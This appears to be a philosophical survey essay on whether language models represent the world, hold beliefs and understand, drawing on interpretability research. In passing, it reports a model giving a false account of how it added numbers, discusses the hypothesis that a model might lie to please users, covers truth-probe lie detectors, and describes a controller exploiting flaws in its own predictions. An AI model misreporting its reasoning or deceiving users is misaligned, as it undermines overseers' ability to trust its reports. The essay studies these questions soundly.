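In 2024 Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to its activations. When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but where it worked, the model was using a relation between activations that corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital.

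In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared three small language models' activations for colour words, such as "violet" and "olive", with a standard map of how colours look to people, and found a modest match. Locke's blind man could have learned from other people's words that scarlet is similar to orange. People write about similar colours in similar ways, so the models may match the colours only because they match the writing.

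Researchers had recovered rough maps from word statistics long before Llama-2, and in 2012 Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh recovered one of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. A text can therefore yield a good map whether or not the places in it exist. So a map recovered from a language model gives no reason by itself to think that the model represents France rather than what people write about France.

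Williams proposes an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. People often mention Sydney with Australia and Lagos with Nigeria, although neither city is the capital. Researchers could change a model's activations to better match either the real relations between countries and capitals or the relations suggested by word counts, and see which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues changed only the match with real coordinates, so their experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

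What counts as improvement depends on how the model was trained. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, "Warsaw" would still be the most likely word to follow "The capital of Poland is", but it would no longer be true. Williams holds that a model with only pretraining should be judged by whether it predicts likely words, and one also trained on human ratings by whether its answers are true. Gurnee and Tegmark found the best-known map inside a language model in Llama-2 models that had only pretraining, so on Williams's view those models' only task was to predict text. Nobody has shown that Llama-2 uses a map of the world to make its predictions, though it might.

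The random-walk taxi network passes more of the test, because changing its position on the map changes its turns in the right way. But its training routes came from a digital map. If that map had left out a street, the network would have left it out too and predicted its test routes just as well. The network succeeds because it matches the digital map, and it matches Manhattan only as far as that map is accurate.

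Few of these results come from models that were recent in late 2026. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and the taxi and orbit networks are much smaller than commercial systems. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often allowed different continuations after sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. Newer models might do much better on that test, which requires only their answers. To find out whether they have better internal maps, outside researchers would need access to activations that companies usually keep private.

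### Do different models converge on one reality?

If networks trained on different data agreed about the structure of things, that might be a reason to think they had found the structure of the world. This is the thought behind Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis. To measure agreement, they give two networks the same set of items, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. For a network f, a table called a kernel records how similar its activations are for each pair of items:

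K_f(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

The two networks are aligned to the extent that their tables agree. Huh and colleagues' main measure counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. If the photograph of a cat is closest to those of a dog and a fox, and the caption "a cat" is closest to "a dog" and "a lion", the photograph and caption share one neighbour out of two. Alignment between language and image models rose as the language models improved, but only to about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that score indicates strong alignment.

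In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that part of the rise came from the way agreement was measured. Larger networks have more activations and more layers to compare, and comparing 30 layers of one network with 30 of another, then reporting the best of the 900 results, will produce some agreement by chance. They calculated how much agreement appears when the items are shuffled so that photographs no longer match their captions, and corrected for it. Much of the convergence on overall structure disappeared. Agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, so the networks share something, but much less than the original claim suggested.

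Landau and Keren's objection to the hypothesis would apply even to a perfect alignment score. Two networks could agree completely and both be wrong, for example by placing a cat with elephant skin among the elephants. Kernel agreement provides no standard for judging the shared grouping mistaken, so it cannot distinguish "elephant" from "elephant or anything with that skin". Landau and Keren recommend studying what each state does for the network in a particular task. This seems right, though alignment is still useful evidence of another kind. If networks that learned from photographs and from text group things the same way, the grouping is less likely to be only a quirk of how people write.

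### Video and action

Training on video alone does not solve the problem. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls and squares that moved and collided according to simple laws. The generators predicted new videos almost perfectly when these were similar to the training videos, but failed when speeds or combinations went beyond those in training. One generator was trained only on red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, it soon turned the ball into a square. It had learned that blue things are square, which was true in every training video, just as elephant skin had always gone with elephants. Locke's account of how people acquire the idea of gold allows this mistake, because the learner combines qualities that happen to have occurred together.

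A system can find such mistakes by acting. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to predict what would happen next in a video game where monsters throw fireballs. They then trained a small controller entirely on those predictions. At first the controller learned to move in ways that made the predicted monsters stop throwing fireballs, which earned a high score in the predictions but failed in the game. Making the predictions less certain reduced the problem, and the controller then did well in the game. Trying the controller in the game exposed the error, which agreement among the predictions would not have done.

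Larger systems now do this with physical objects. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. To move a cup, it predicts the results of several possible movements, picks the one whose predicted result is most like a picture of the goal, makes that movement and looks again. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. It therefore tries out actions in a model before taking them, as Craik described, which nobody has found Othello-GPT doing.

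V-JEPA 2's control of a robot arm makes a stronger case that some of its states are about the cup, since the arm either closes on a real cup or closes on nothing. The case is less direct on theories that base content on training. V-JEPA 2 was trained to predict its own encoding of later frames, not to grasp anything, and its successes with the arm did not change its weights. Its states could have the function of predicting what a camera will record, which raises the distance problem again, with the camera in place of the frog's retina. Robots that learn from whether they picked something up avoid most of this difficulty, because training would not preserve a state that predicted the camera image but led the arm to miss the cup.

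## 2022–2026: from representation to belief, understanding and intentionality

The taxi network placed the taxi at the wrong intersection, but few people would say that it believed the taxi was there. A belief usually connects with other beliefs and can guide many different actions, whereas that network only predicted the next turn. Language models are better candidates for having beliefs because they can discuss almost anything. In 2022 researchers began to look inside them for a state that marks statements as true.

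### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The state should usually mark statements correctly as true or false on subjects the model has had every chance to learn about, such as capital cities.
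- **Coherence.** If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also give the same verdict when someone rewords a statement, and it should work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- **Uniformity.** Researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whatever the subject. A direction in the activations that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail.
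- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it works out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people with false beliefs still have beliefs, because truth is easier to test than reasonableness and true beliefs would help explain why models succeed. They grant that a developer who controls a model's training text could, like Descartes's demon, give it beliefs that were reasonable but false. Accuracy is therefore a good condition for finding beliefs, though a model could have beliefs that don't meet it. Once researchers can reliably read a model's true beliefs, they can use the same method to look for false ones.

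### Probes that could not cope with "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true. None of their statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the method on negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They used Meta's LLaMA 30b, according to the blog post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. On a set of common facts, negating the statements reduced accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would score. Training the probes on other negated statements did not solve the problem.

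A probe might fail in this way if it detected only that "Paris" and "capital of France" are associated. It would then classify both the statement and its negation as true. If such a probe classified 80 per cent of the original statements correctly and "not" had no effect on its output, it would classify only 20 per cent of their negations correctly.

*Truth is universal* traces the failure to two directions in the activations. Apart from an average for the topic, the activations for a statement are roughly

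τ t_G + τp t_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of statement, but t_P reverses when the statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on ordinary statements has no reason to prefer one direction, so it may use both. Suppose that the directions are at right angles and equally strong, and that the probe adds up what it finds along each. It gets 1 + 1 = 2 for a true ordinary statement and −2 for a false one. For a true negated statement it gets 1 − 1 = 0, and for a false one −1 + 1 = 0, so it can only guess. If t_P is the stronger of the two, the probe will do worse than guessing.

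A classifier that allowed for both directions distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95 per cent. This is much better evidence of accuracy and coherence, but the classifier may still be detecting something that only correlates with truth. Researchers have to test probes on facts that nobody seriously disputes, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that for these facts "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and with "accepted by scientists". The same difficulty arose over whether a model's states are about Paris or about what people believe about Paris.

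Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find a model's beliefs without telling the probe which statements were true. Their probe gives a statement x and its negation probabilities of being true, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

[p(x) − (1 − p(not x))]² + [min(p(x), p(not x))]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the other part penalises probabilities close to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, for example, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. The method relies only on coherence, and properties other than truth are coherent too. A probe could instead find "true in the Sherlock Holmes stories", because adding "not" to a sentence also reverses whether it is true in the stories. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also generalised badly.

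None of these results shows that a model uses the state. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested this in 2023 by shifting the activations of Llama-2 models along a direction that separated true statements from false ones. The models then often labelled false statements as true, and true ones as false. So the direction affects how a model labels statements when asked, but a belief should also affect what the model does when nobody mentions truth, such as which train it recommends to someone travelling to Paris.

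### Degrees of confidence

People believe some things more firmly than others, and it is hard to measure this in a model. Millière and Buckner describe the doubts that Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raised in 2025 about the usual methods. If researchers ask the model how confident it is, the answer depends partly on chance, because the model picks its words at random from the likely ones. If they ask the same question many times and count the answers, the result depends on the "temperature", a setting that makes the choice of words more or less random. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.3. Halving the temperature squares both numbers and rescales them, so "Paris" now gets

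0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84.

The user has changed how often the model answers "Paris" without changing anything the model has learned. Researchers could read the original probability directly, but it is the probability of a token rather than of a claim. A model might give "Paris" a low probability as the first word of its answer only because it was about to write "The capital is Paris".

### Representations without a settled agent

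Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that language models meet conditions drawn from the main theories of representation. On this view, the models' states carry information, affect what the models write, support something like ordinary reasoning, and match the structure of what they represent. Training has also selected these states, in roughly the sense that teleosemantics requires.

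Some of their evidence concerns things a network never observes directly. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. Suppose, for example, that a hidden switch produces a 1 with probability 0.9 in position A and 0.2 in position B. Someone who considers both positions equally likely and then sees a 1 should give A a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. The arrangement of the networks' activations matched the probabilities an ideal observer would reach this way. This comes closer to a degree of belief than a record of an Othello board does, although the networks could use these probabilities only to predict the sequence.

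Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that models have beliefs. On most theories, a system must have both beliefs and desires to have either. A person who believes it is raining, for example, will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Interpretationists, such as Dennett, attribute beliefs and desires to a system when they best explain what it does. On this view, a system whose behaviour is too disorganised to explain in this way would have neither, even if it represented a great deal.

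There is some evidence of organised behaviour. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers if it had already played the other role. Programs that write software are more impressive, because they break a task into parts, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. But users set their goals, and they often start each session with no memory of the last. Their behaviour also has several influences, including training and the developer's instructions, with no clear order of priority.

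Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in how someone words a request can change what the model does. They consider two explanations. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own short-lived beliefs, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its inconsistent answers might be lies. The second explanation is risky because it could excuse any inconsistency. To test it, researchers would need to read the model's beliefs without relying on its answers, and the probes cannot yet do this reliably.

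The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a person believes something only if they can give it up when the evidence is against it. A model's weights do not change after training, which might seem to rule out beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust to new information within a conversation. If a user shows a model a notice that a bridge has closed, the model can plan a route around it. In the next conversation, the model may send people over the bridge again. The model arguably changed its mind, but only for that one conversation.

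### The argument from ordinary talk

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from what people observe when they use a chatbot. On their account, ChatGPT understands and answers the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They argue that answering a question normally involves having a belief about the answer and intending to give it, and that having one belief involves having many others. They conclude that ChatGPT has a full set of beliefs, desires and intentions.

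Cappelen and Dever also answer two objections to this conclusion. One is the familiar claim that a language model only completes text, which they liken to calling a hundred-dollar bill just dyed linen and cotton. The other is that a system that makes bizarre mistakes can't have a mind. They reply that children make bizarre mistakes too, and nobody doubts that children have minds. These replies are good, but the positive case for the conclusion still depends on taking ordinary descriptions of chatbots literally.

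The obvious objection is that ordinary descriptions ignore how a system works. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a list of all possible exchanges. Anyone who talked to it would say that it understood their questions, and most people would take this back on learning about the list. So learning how a system works can overturn an ordinary description of it. Cappelen and Dever can reply that language models do not work like Block's machine. Millière and Buckner report that models write text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But people learned this by studying the models, not by chatting with them, and Cappelen and Dever deny that studying a model's mechanisms can help anyone discover its mental states.

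### Propositional interpretability

David Chalmers has proposed that researchers use the mechanisms inside AI systems to describe those systems in terms of "generalised" propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, hoping or doubting that something is the case. Generalised attitudes play some of the roles of belief and desire but may lack others, so the programme does not require models to have minds like ours. An ambitious version, which Chalmers calls thought logging, would record all of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

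This requires more than most current methods provide. Finding that features for Paris and France are active in a model doesn't show whether the model is representing that Paris is in France, that France's president is in Paris, or that somebody has asked whether Paris is in France. A log would have to record both the proposition and the model's attitude to it.

In recent work, Adam Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model the activations of another model and trained it to answer questions about them in English. Goldstein and Levinstein cite this as evidence that researchers can find structure in activations without choosing in advance what to look for. The method looks like a step towards thought logging. But if the trained model reports that the other model believes Paris is in France, it may only be repeating what it learned in its own training. The best tests would be cases in which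 the two models have learned different things.

### Three tiers of understanding

Understanding seems to require a system to connect the things it represents. Beckmann and Queloz take this idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote of an understanding that consists in "seeing connections". They distinguish three tiers of understanding.

Conceptual understanding involves connecting different appearances of the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responded to descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF" and to text about the bridge in several languages. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which distinguishes it from a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general, though such a feature would respond to some of the same text.

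Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts to form facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Beckmann and Queloz also include tracking facts that change, as Othello-GPT does with its board. The connections a model forms can be limited. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. A person who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can usually also name Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 seems to have stored a connection that worked mainly in one direction, so it also did badly on coherence.

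Principled understanding connects many facts by a rule. The clearest example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. On a twelve-hour clock, for instance, 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After thousands more rounds of training, it began to get the new ones right. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and to combine them using

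cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where a and b are the numbers and w converts them into angles. On the clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. Once the network had this method, it lost the parts that had stored individual sums. Beckmann and Queloz note that networks often become simpler inside at the point when they start to generalise, as one would expect if a rule had replaced a list.

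### Many mechanisms side by side

Beckmann and Queloz argue that commercial models differ greatly from people because they run several mechanisms for the same task in parallel. Anthropic's researchers found an example in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

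People also combine rough estimates with exact rules, so using more than one method doesn't show a lack of understanding. It matters more whether the system can detect when its methods disagree. A person who got 95 by one method and 85 by another would usually stop and check, while a model may add up the evidence and write the likelier answer without checking. It can therefore understand a principle in one part of its network without using it in another, so a yes-or-no answer about whether it understands is misleading.

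Parallel mechanisms also make beliefs harder to find. Uniformity requires one way of reading truth to work across all subjects, but a model might represent truth in several ways at once. The model's false description of carrying the one is a further reason not to rely on models' self-descriptions, although it concerns the model's calculation rather than its beliefs about the answer.

### Whether aboutness requires consciousness

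Some philosophers think that none of this evidence could show original intentionality, because only conscious beings have it. In 1990 Searle defended the connection principle, which says that a mental state can be about something only if it is, or could become, conscious. He argued that people always think of things in a particular way. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O. While the desire is unconscious, only events in neurons are occurring, and Searle held that no description of neurons or behaviour settles which of the two the person wants. He concluded that the unconscious state counts as a desire for water only because it could cause a conscious one.

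Terence Horgan, John Tienson and other defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that the basic kind of aboutness comes from what experience is like. The experience of seeing a red ball presents something red and round, and would present the same thing to a brain in a vat. They also argue that only experience makes content definite. Causes and functions leave it partly open whether the frog's cells represent a fly or a small dark thing, and they might likewise leave open whether a person is thinking of a rabbit or a connected set of rabbit parts. But the person seems to know which. If this is right, a model without experiences has only derived intentionality, however well its states pass the tests.

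Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, reply that two ways of thinking about the same thing can be distinguished by their effects. Oedipus's two representations of his mother led him to act differently. Likewise, a model's state for water might lead it to write about thirst, while its state for H₂O led it to write about molecules. Functionalists can also appeal to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in one area but can often point to a light there. Something in the brain seems to represent where the light is, although the person isn't conscious of it and may be unable to become conscious of it. Searle would have to say that this brain process is not about the light, which makes it harder to explain how the person can point to it.

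Experience may not make content definite either. It is hard to say how thinking of a rabbit feels different from thinking of a connected set of rabbit parts without saying that the thoughts have different contents, which is what needed explaining. Putnam's twins on Earth and Twin Earth have the same experiences but talk about different liquids. Consciousness may be necessary for some kinds of thought, but these arguments do not show that every state with a standard of correctness must be conscious or potentially conscious.

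### The person who copies hieroglyphs

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough for meaning. He imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but they mean nothing to that person. A conscious language model might likewise produce sentences that mean nothing to it.

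The example shows that a conscious being can produce signs without understanding them, as Searle does in the Chinese Room. It is less effective against phenomenal intentionality, because the person copying the sign still sees a bird shape and notices that it faces left. These experiences are about the sign and could be mistaken. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality say that experiences have their own content, not that a conscious being gives meaning to every mark it draws.

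Krzanowski thinks that meaning also requires commitment to the truth, so that a system's beliefs can be right or wrong for the system itself and it can in principle recognise its mistakes. He accepts that a sufficiently complex system might develop this commitment, but finds no mechanism for it in current models. He points out that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would write fluent nonsense. This is a good reason not to infer meaning from fluency, but it does not show that the output of a model trained on sensible text also lacks meaning, because sensible text contains regularities about cities or bridges that a model can learn and nonsense does not.

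### How this differs from Descartes

Under both the consciousness requirement and Descartes's view, a machine that only behaves intelligently does not think. But Descartes's reason was that matter cannot think, and neither Searle's argument nor Horgan and Tienson's depends on this claim. If engineers built a conscious machine, Searle, Horgan and Tienson could accept that its thoughts were about things, whereas Descartes would deny that the machine itself was thinking.

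They also disagree about where content comes from. Descartes did not think consciousness alone explained what an idea presented, since he also required the idea to have a cause with enough reality. Locke is in some ways closer to the modern requirement, because he tied ideas to consciousness without ruling out that matter could think.

### Moral status

Showing that a model represents the world does not settle whether people owe it anything for its own sake. On many views, a being has this kind of moral status only if it can feel pleasure or pain, or has desires that others can satisfy or frustrate. Othello-GPT has states that can be right or wrong about a board, but nothing suggests that it minds being wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein say that desires may be relevant to whether a system can be harmed, but that consciousness may also be necessary, and they leave open whether models have desires.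 Representation may not even be necessary for moral status, since a creature could suffer without representing anything if Malebranche was right that pain represents nothing. To find out whether a model can be harmed, researchers therefore need evidence about its feelings or desires, which finding a map of France in its activations does not provide.
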